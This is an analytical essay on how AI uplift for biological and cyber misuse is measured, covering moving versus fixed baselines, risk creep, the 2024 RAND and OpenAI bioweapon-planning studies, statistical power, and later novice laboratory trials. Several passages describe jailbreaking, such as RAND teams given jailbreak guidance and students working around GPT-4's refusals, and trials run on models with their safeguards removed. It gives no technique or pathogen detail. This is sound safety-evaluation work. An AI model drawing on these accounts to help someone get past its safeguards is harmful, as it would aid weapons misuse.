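No baseline is right for every purpose, but changing it midway through an argument is a mistake. The sceptics claimed that the models of 2023 and 2024 added nothing dangerous to *web search*. If they defend the same claim about later models by comparing them with other recent models, they have replaced it with a much weaker one. In the table, the novice's chance of success is only 2 points higher with the new model than with the best open-weight model, but it is five times as high as with search alone.

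### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

The draft scale for grading jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 includes an example of a moving baseline. In this hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the free software Log4j, which a huge number of programs used to log their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021.

In the version set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is extremely valuable to an attacker and the draft rates it as severe. In the present-day version, the model does the same thing, but the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it. The attacker gains nothing, so the score for added capability is zero and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating.

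This seems right for Log4Shell, because it would be odd to treat the rediscovery of a famous flaw as an emergency. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its Claude Fable 5 model. It aims to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to tolerate searches for flaws that those models can find.

Still, Log4Shell is an example unusually favourable to the case for a moving baseline. Once scanners could detect the flaw, both attackers and defenders could find it, but defenders could then fix it, so the danger fell as the baseline rose. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) likewise observes that a capability that is advanced today may later become routine defensive practice.

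In biology, the spread of a dangerous capability does not guarantee better defences. If five companies released models that could coach a novice through making a pathogen, a sixth such model would add little uplift over the other five. But nobody would be better protected, because these releases would not have produced a vaccine. A low score against a moving baseline is reassuring only if defences have improved along with the baseline. This may be a good reason for Anthropic to use a moving baseline for software flaws and a 2023 baseline for novel biological weapons.

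### Small steps that add up

Suppose a regulator blocks any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by more than 2 percentage points over the best model already available. The chance starts at 1%, and ten releases each raise it by 1 point. All ten pass, and the chance reaches 11%. With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage from each success, expected damage rises from $10 million a year to $110 million. If the regulator had measured each model against the original 1%, it would have blocked the third.

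*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger, in which each model looks safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep". The paper also found that developers' policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* makes the point about combined risk more bluntly, with the example of ten companies each adding 1% to the risk in the same month. Its author concedes that the sum overstates the effect.

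Competition could make the baseline rise faster. Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Under such a rule, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company would struggle to persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also contrasts AI with most mature safety-critical industries, which use a stable baseline to judge whether a system is acceptable.

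The reply is that a regulator deciding on one release can change only the risk that release adds. If an open-weight model already gives attackers an 8% chance of success and the new model would give them 10%, blocking the new model prevents an increase of 2 percentage points. The other 8 remain either way, so counting them against the new model would deny honest users its benefits without reducing that risk.

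Developers make a version of this argument about themselves. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic argues in its 2026 policy that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company dropped its earlier commitment to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what others did, though it said the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

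The reply is sound as a point about a single decision, but it is easy to underestimate what one release adds. Williams and colleagues list conditions that must hold for a company to match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing the risk of misuse. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold, since different models have different strengths. The company would also need reliable information about its rival's capabilities and safeguards, which it often won't have.

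The reply is also weaker for a regulator than for a company, because a regulator seldom decides on only one release. Williams and colleagues offer an analogy in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have died anyway, but an inspector responsible for all five mines could have prevented the death. Similarly, a regulator can limit the total risk from the developers under its authority, although it can't do much about foreign developers or weights that people have already downloaded.

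A regulator can therefore use uplift over currently available tools to see what blocking one release would achieve, and uplift over the tools available at a fixed date to see how far the total has climbed. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it believes that they add little to the risk from other developers' models. For the tenth model in the invented series, a regulator using both baselines would see an increase of 1 point over its predecessor and 10 points over the starting level. It might still approve the release, but it would know that the limit on each step was not controlling the total.

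## The biological studies of 2024 and what a null result shows

Early evidence about chatbots and biological weapons lacked a comparison group. Peppin and colleagues describe a 2023 exercise in which three small groups of students with no scientific training used language models to gather information about dangerous pathogens. Its organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but nobody checked how much the students could have found with a search engine. In January 2024, OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published a study that included this check. Neither found a statistically significant difference between people with a model and people without one, so both are null results. Peppin and colleagues later relied on both studies to argue that popular concern was greater than the evidence justified.

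### The RAND exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had researchers play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. The main experiment had 12 teams of three people, with three teams working on each of four fictional scenarios. The attackers in these scenarios ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model called LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues assigned these tools at random. They deliberately did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023.

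Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. A typical team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to working with language models. Every team received a short introduction to AI assistants that included some guidance on jailbreaking. The teams produced written plans and did no laboratory work.

Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans on a 9-point scale, where 1 meant unworkable and 9 meant flawless. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then scored them again. The main measure, viability, was the square root of the product of the biological and operational scores. A plan with 3 for both gets a viability of 3, but a plan with 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

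| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| **Viability** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%. Even the biggest gain in the table, LLM A's 0.88 points for operational feasibility, had a p-value of 0.14. No team's plan reached the part of the scale labelled satisfactory.

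Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with access to a model. Two of these teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25, among the worst of all. Access to a model evidently did not make them competent planners. But no similar team worked with the internet alone, so the models may still have helped them a little.

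The third extra team, made up of skilled jailbreakers, got the highest score in the study, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues went through the team's chat logs and attributed its success to careful reading of scientific papers, with little contribution from the model, so the score does not prove that jailbreaks matter. The score was also probably too high, because only four experts marked the plan and it skipped the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had access to a model.

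The teams reported that LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to the internet. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead", and another found the model very hard to jailbreak. LLM B answered more readily. One of its teams could easily get around the safeguards, while another sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer. But its users had to check its answers, and one team thought the checking might cancel out the benefit.

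Refusals therefore slowed the teams down, but they probably don't explain the whole result. If refusals had been the main obstacle, the teams using the more permissive model should have scored higher, but they scored lower. The two models differed in other ways, and the gap in scores could easily be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that the answers the teams did get weren't much use.

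### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. They worked individually on five written tasks, one for each stage OpenAI distinguished: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The tasks concerned different biological agents so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants had up to five hours under supervision, and most needed about three.

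Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 10.

| Average gain from GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it had made. GPT-4 didn't save people time, and they didn't find the tasks any easier with it. OpenAI also warned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect models' tendency to write long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

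The marking scheme could have hidden some of the help GPT-4 gave. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score much like someone who got nothing right. The scheme is a sensible way to judge whether a plan would work, since one failed step can ruin it, but it is less good at showing whether a model brought someone closer to a working plan.

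The two studies were also less independent than they look. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, supplied 18 of the 45 people on RAND's teams and two of RAND's eight judges. It also wrote OpenAI's tasks and marking scheme, and one of its experts marked the answers. If Gryphon was wrong about what a good plan looks like, that could have affected both results.

### Models with and without refusals

Both of RAND's models refused dangerous questions, and so did the standard version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its students. OpenAI's experts had a research version that answered such questions directly, so they did not need jailbreaks.

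This difference matters because the argument for checking models before release concerns what a model could do once its safeguards have failed. RAND tested each model together with its safeguards, and most of the people using the models had only a brief introduction to jailbreaking, so its null result could have come from good refusals as easily as from a harmless model. Only the expert half of OpenAI's study measured what GPT-4 could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. OpenAI listed this, its larger sample and its shorter tasks as possible reasons why its results looked less reassuring than RAND's.

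OpenAI's study can't show whether refusals account for the gap between the experts' 0.88 points and the students' 0.25, because it never tested the combinations of group and model needed to tell.

| Gain in accuracy | GPT-4 with refusals | GPT-4 without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | Not tested | 0.88 |
| **Students** | 0.25 | Not tested |

The experts differed from the students in expertise as well as in the version of the model they used. A trained biologist can ask more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, and OpenAI did find that the experts asked more detailed questions. But about half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The research version also differed in ways unrelated to safety. It wrote longer lists, gave more figures and was more likely to cite sources, some of which it had made up. Any of these differences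 could have widened or narrowed the gap between the two groups' gains. Each gain is a rough estimate from 50 people, so the difference between them is even less certain.

Refusals probably held the students back somewhat. OpenAI searched the transcripts for refusals and found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though both figures include a few technical errors. When it used GPT-4 to classify the responses instead, the gap was much smaller, with 28 cases among the students and 17 among the experts. OpenAI also saw students spend a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. But none of this shows how much better the students would have done without refusals.

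To find that out, researchers have to give both versions of a model to the same kind of people. OpenAI did this later that year in a trial described in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse.

Suppose that in such a trial people score 4 with the internet, 4.2 with the ordinary model and 6 with the version that never refuses. The model's hazard is then 2 points, and its refusals remove 1.8 of those points as long as nobody bypasses the refusals. A trial that tested only the ordinary model would have found a gain of 0.2 and made the model look harmless.

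### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

When a result isn't statistically significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be equally compatible with a worrying one. How informative a null result is depends on the study's statistical power, which is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

Power depends on the number of participants and on how large the effect is compared with the ordinary variation between people. Statisticians measure that variation by the standard deviation. If most people's scores fall within 2 points of the average, the standard deviation is about 2, and a gain of 1 point is half a standard deviation. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5% test, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is roughly:

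*people per group = 16 ÷ (gain in standard deviations)²*

With 25 people per group, the smallest gain a study has an 80% chance of detecting is 0.8 standard deviations, the square root of 16/25. Detecting a gain half that size takes four times as many people.

The last column of the table below shows how much a null result should change someone's mind, assuming they initially thought a gain of the stated size and no gain were equally likely.

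| True gain, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 25 per group | People per group for 80% power | Probability that the gain exists, after a null result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 394 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 64 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 26 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 17 | 7% |

A null result from a study of this size is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but almost no evidence against a small one. Such a study would miss a gain of half a standard deviation more often than not.

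OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. If the standard deviation of accuracy scores on a task was 2 points, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.6 points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88 points, the size it observed among experts. These figures are for a single test, and OpenAI's adjustment for multiple comparisons set a stricter threshold for statistical significance.

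RAND's study was much smaller, with four teams in one group and eight in the other. Mouton and colleagues reported that they could have detected a change of about 1 point in viability. Judging from their published scores, this seems to be the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. If the models had truly improved plans by 1 point, the study would have had only about an even chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required a true improvement of around 1.4 points. Mouton and colleagues thought that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams, but even that looks like too few.

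A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly by giving the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval for RAND's main result runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. For LLM A alone, it extends nearly 2 points in either direction. An improvement of 2 points would turn a plan with significant flaws into one with several modest flaws. The study neither found nor ruled out such an effect for LLM A.

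Both studies stated headline conclusions that were stronger than these figures support. RAND reported as a key finding that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models of the time. According to Walsh, RAND concluded in its final report and press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. In the body of the report, however, Mouton and colleagues write that their results could not disprove the existence of risk. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", but its figure of 0.88 points for experts is a best estimate, not an upper limit, and any confidence interval around it extends higher.

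Besides running the significance test, Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and found no output that gave a team meaningful help beyond what the internet offered. The teams' own accounts of LLM A mostly agreed. Reading logs is less objective than comparing scores, but it can reveal things that 12 scores would miss. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for combining the two kinds of evidence, because studies of this sort will usually be too small for significance tests to settle the question.

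### A test that can show a model is safe

An ordinary significance test assumes that a model has no effect unless there is strong evidence that it does. This is a reasonable way to test a new drug's benefits, because it stops companies from selling drugs that don't work. But it is a poor way to test for danger, because smaller and sloppier studies are more likely to find no significant difference. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by recruiting few people.

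OpenAI similarly noted in its study that it wanted a "tripwire" to warn of dangerous models, and that for this purpose a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. One remedy is to accept more false alarms. If OpenAI had tolerated a 20% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%, a single test with 25 people per group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about half a standard deviation.

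The other remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. Researchers decide in advance on the largest gain they would tolerate, and they call the model safe only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below that limit. RAND's interval reached 0.8 points of viability, so its study would have been inconclusive with a limit of 0.5, but the model would have passed with a limit of 1. Choosing the limit is difficult, and OpenAI admitted that nobody knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

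Developers have mostly continued to use the ordinary test. In Meta's trial, reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), teams of two spent six hours planning a biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta ran a preliminary study to check that its sample was large enough. This was an improvement, but any sample can reliably detect only effects above a certain size. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the risk from releasing the models to be low.

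*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, counts a gain as material only if it is statistically significant and covers at least 10% of the scale. The size requirement is useful because a very large study can find a significant effect that is too small to matter. But a small study can still miss a gain that covers much more than 10% of the scale. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) still draws the old inference from a null result. It describes a small trial comparing Beam with another model, Kimi K3, and acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers novices material help.

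### The dispute over OpenAI's significance tests

In February 2024 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test and so understated the danger. He objected to its use of the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for studies that make many comparisons. Someone who runs 50 tests at the 5% level should expect two or three significant results by chance. The correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with 50 tests each p-value must be below 0.1%.

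Marcus thought correcting for multiple comparisons made sense for a researcher who searches data without a hypothesis. But he argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and that a single question needs no correction. OpenAI's own footnote supports him to some extent. The company wrote that the difference would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

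Marcus was also concerned that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. OpenAI had counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. On one task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached it, compared with 1 of the 25 without. Marcus noted that this was a fourfold difference, and that a single malicious expert who succeeded could do enormous harm.

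One argument for the correction is that OpenAI made many comparisons. It had five measures, five tasks and two groups of people, which allowed up to 50 tests, and it wanted to know which stages GPT-4 helped with as well as whether it helped overall. If OpenAI had reported every uncorrected result below 5%, some would probably have been flukes. It could also have been criticised for picking total accuracy as the main measure after seeing the data. OpenAI conceded in the study that significance tests guard against false positives rather than false negatives, and it did not claim that GPT-4 had no effect. It took its results as a sign that the version without refusals might help experts find information.

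Marcus seems to be right about the main question. Total accuracy was the natural thing to test first, and on that test the GPT-4 result looks like weak evidence of a real effect. The correction was appropriate for claims about particular tasks but was a poor basis for an overall verdict.

His other arguments are weaker. The same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 group, they would have tended to do better on every task. The fourfold difference rests on the five people who reached the threshold. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach it anyway, there would still be about a 17% chance of at least four of them landing in the GPT-4 group. Marcus also picked this task out after seeing the results, and the correction exists to account for that kind of selection.

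A real increase from 4% to 16% would be serious, but a trial would need nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Marcus called for a larger study of experts, with one test specified in advance and no Bonferroni correction, which would have settled most of the disagreement.

### What the studies did to the 2023 argument

The two studies support the claim that the models of 2023 added little to people's ability to plan a biological attack, which is slightly weaker than what critics of regulation had claimed. RAND's teams did about as well with a search engine as with a model, and OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. A very large effect would probably have shown up in at least one study. In the same month, a US government commission on biotechnology similarly concluded that language models did not significantly increase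 the risk because they offered no new information.

The test of GPT-4 without refusals, which is the more relevant one if safeguards fail, found gains, though they were not statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues accurately wrote that the available evidence suggested no statistically significant uplift, but a reader could easily take this to mean that researchers had shown there was no effect.

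The studies weakened the case for checking models before release less than it may seem, because Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded the point about existing models and based their case on later ones. The studies did remove one possible argument for urgency, that jailbreaks of 2023 chatbots had already made biological attacks much easier to plan.

The studies revealed little about later models. Mouton and colleagues said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful for planning an attack, and that the next generation might or might not be useful for it. OpenAI thought future systems might give malicious people sizeable help. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence reports that later in 2024 OpenAI tested a new model, o1-preview, and found it significantly more useful than Google for helping trained experts plan an attack, which had not been true of GPT-4o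 or older models. The null result for GPT-4 was therefore no longer a good guide to OpenAI's newest model by the end of the year.

Neither study tested whether people could carry out the plans they had written. A model that improves written plans might not help someone who can't work with live cultures, and a model that doesn't improve them might still be very useful to someone trying to work out why an experiment failed.

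## Better answers versus working laboratory skill

The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024 tested only written plans. Researchers have since measured uplift in answering questions about biology, planning laboratory work and doing that work. The results differ a great deal by activity, so a claim that AI gives novices "biological uplift" means little without naming the activity.

### Tacit knowledge

The results probably differ partly because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A recipe can tell a baker to knead dough until it is smooth, but the baker learns how smooth it should be only by handling dough. Biologists similarly learn to judge by eye whether cells are healthy and to work without contaminating them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that for an untrained person,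 skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, notes that the distinction between knowledge and skill has shaped research on the subject from the start.

Someone can therefore do well at one activity and badly at the next. A person who answers every exam question correctly may still write a poor plan, because planning also requires thinking of the questions. An untrained person may then fail to carry out a good plan. Someone with a flawed plan can still succeed by looking at the result of a failed experiment, working out what went wrong and trying again. Test scores may thus overstate or understate what a person could do in a laboratory.

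### Answering questions

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from tests of knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten novices from fields such as English, film and psychology spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single longer task, either with models or with the internet alone. Participants using models could compare answers from several of the best available in mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

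Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure seems to be a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), because accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high. The gain is large by either measure, and even the low end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

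Four of the eight sets also had scores from experts working without models, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while experts scored 22%. On a test of molecular biology techniques, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%. However, the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts. A novice with a model and more time could often find an answer that a hurried virologist missed, which is impressive but doesn't mean the novice knew more virology.

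The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, nearly twice the novices' score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices trusted the models too little. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which of several models to trust. If they are right, uplift could grow without any new model, as people get better at using the ones they have.

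The models made no significant difference on one set, a long virology design task for which the organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58% without models and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. An error in the task's instructions makes this result harder to interpret, but it may mean that much of the models' value on other tasks came from finding and sorting information, in which case someone who already had the right paper would gain less from them.

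### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards of the time hardly hindered dangerous use. The figure can't support so strong a conclusion. A language model searched participants' notes about their work for complaints about refusals or filters, and the 89.6% are the people in whose notes it found none. The same analysis recorded refusals by a model in notes from 22% of participants working *without* a model, so its labels are evidently unreliable.

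A lack of complaints could also mean either that participants got past refusals easily or that the models did not refuse. Many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory problems that a student might have, which safeguards are not meant to block. When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of it. So refusals protected some of the more sensitive material, at least from people who did not try to get round them.

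Still, novices got much better answers with these models than without them, and few seem to have found refusals a serious obstacle. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that much misuse needs no jailbreak. A regulator who counted only jailbreaks would therefore have missed most of the uplift in this study.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a malicious user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Their study did not compare the two, and deliberately wrong answers would also mislead honest researchers asking the same question. Anthropic has instead widened the range of questions it restricts. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Fable 5 model passes a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. The 89.6% figure, which concerns the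 safeguards of 2025, is therefore a poor guide to those of 2026.

### Writing a plan

A plan requires many correct answers that fit together. Anthropic has repeatedly tested whether AI helps people write one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and the other also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

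Removing the safeguards avoided the main ambiguity in RAND's study, where refusals might have hidden what the models could do. But the groups were very small. By the rule of thumb for statistical power, a trial with nine people per group can reliably detect only gains of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's early trials as notable but criticise the trials for their size.

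Anthropic later ran harder trials with trained biologists. Its system cards, the documents a developer publishes about a model's tests, include a virology trial for Claude Opus 4.5 and two planning trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives the average number of critical failures in the virology protocols:

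| Model the participants used | Average critical failures per protocol |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

According to the same summary, no participant produced a complete protocol. In the trial of catastrophic scenarios, graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful, but trials like this are probably too noisy to rank successive models reliably. The improvement with Mythos Preview is larger, though it also comes from a single trial.

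Even when plans average 4.3 fatal mistakes, some may have none, and those are the plans that matter. If mistakes occurred independently and at random, about one plan in 735 would have no fatal mistakes at an average of 6.6, and about one in 74 at an average of 4.3. Cutting the average by a third would therefore make a plan without fatal mistakes about ten times as likely. Real mistakes are not independent, because a person who misunderstands one step will often misunderstand the next, so these numbers only illustrate how a modest drop in the average can accompany a large increase in the share of plans without fatal mistakes.

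Graders also judge a plan as written. A trained biologist might notice a critical error in the plan at the bench and correct it, while a novice might ruin a perfect plan by carrying it out badly. Measuring how often either happens requires laboratory trials.

### Doing the work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

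Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though none involved a dangerous pathogen. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and set a goal for each task, but gave no instructions beyond safety training. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

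The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so those classifiers can't explain a null result.

| Share of participants who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% |

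Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because far fewer people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

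The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. People who had them succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis pooling all five tasks estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. The estimate suggests a modest gain, and the interval makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times look unlikely for novices using those models.

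Tacit knowledge explains only part of this. Growing cells was supposed to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so video may convey some of the skill that text can't. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for supplies sooner but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Novices on this task lacked manual skill but also got bad answers, and better models could correct those answers even without teaching the skill.

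The model group could also have used the models more effectively. Everyone had received four hours of training in using them, but 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, which can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed much.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project. And the models were soon out of date. Righetti, one of the trial's authors, notes in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers launched four new frontier models during the trial.

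The comparison with Zhang and colleagues is still striking, because both studies used leading models from mid-2025. Novices with those models gave right answers more than three times as often in Zhang and colleagues' study, but were no more likely to complete the core tasks in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge as well as expertise. Their study was entirely digital, as they acknowledge, and the laboratory trial gives that suggestion little support.

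### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had results more favorable to the models. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person had two attempts at getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that took about three days.

| Number of people who succeeded | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
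|---|---|---|
| Completed the task at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the model made no difference, at least three of the four first-time successes would still fall in the o1 group about 26% of the time by chance. The gap between the groups had also shrunk to one person by the end. Staff gave hints to people who were stuck, which probably helped both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them. The results are consistent with uplift in skill, as the researchers say, but also with no uplift.

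The researchers' observations are more informative than the scores. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that they slowed people down. Because instructions about equipment were a weak point, the researchers suggest that refusing to give them to novices might limit misuse. Such refusals would also hinder students.

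### What forecasters expected

The null result in the Active Site trial surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks.

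| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

Virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But they were closer than the superforecasters on how much models would help. Their forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling, and the pooled estimate was 1.42. The virologists seem to have misjudged how often novices would succeed more than how much models would help them.

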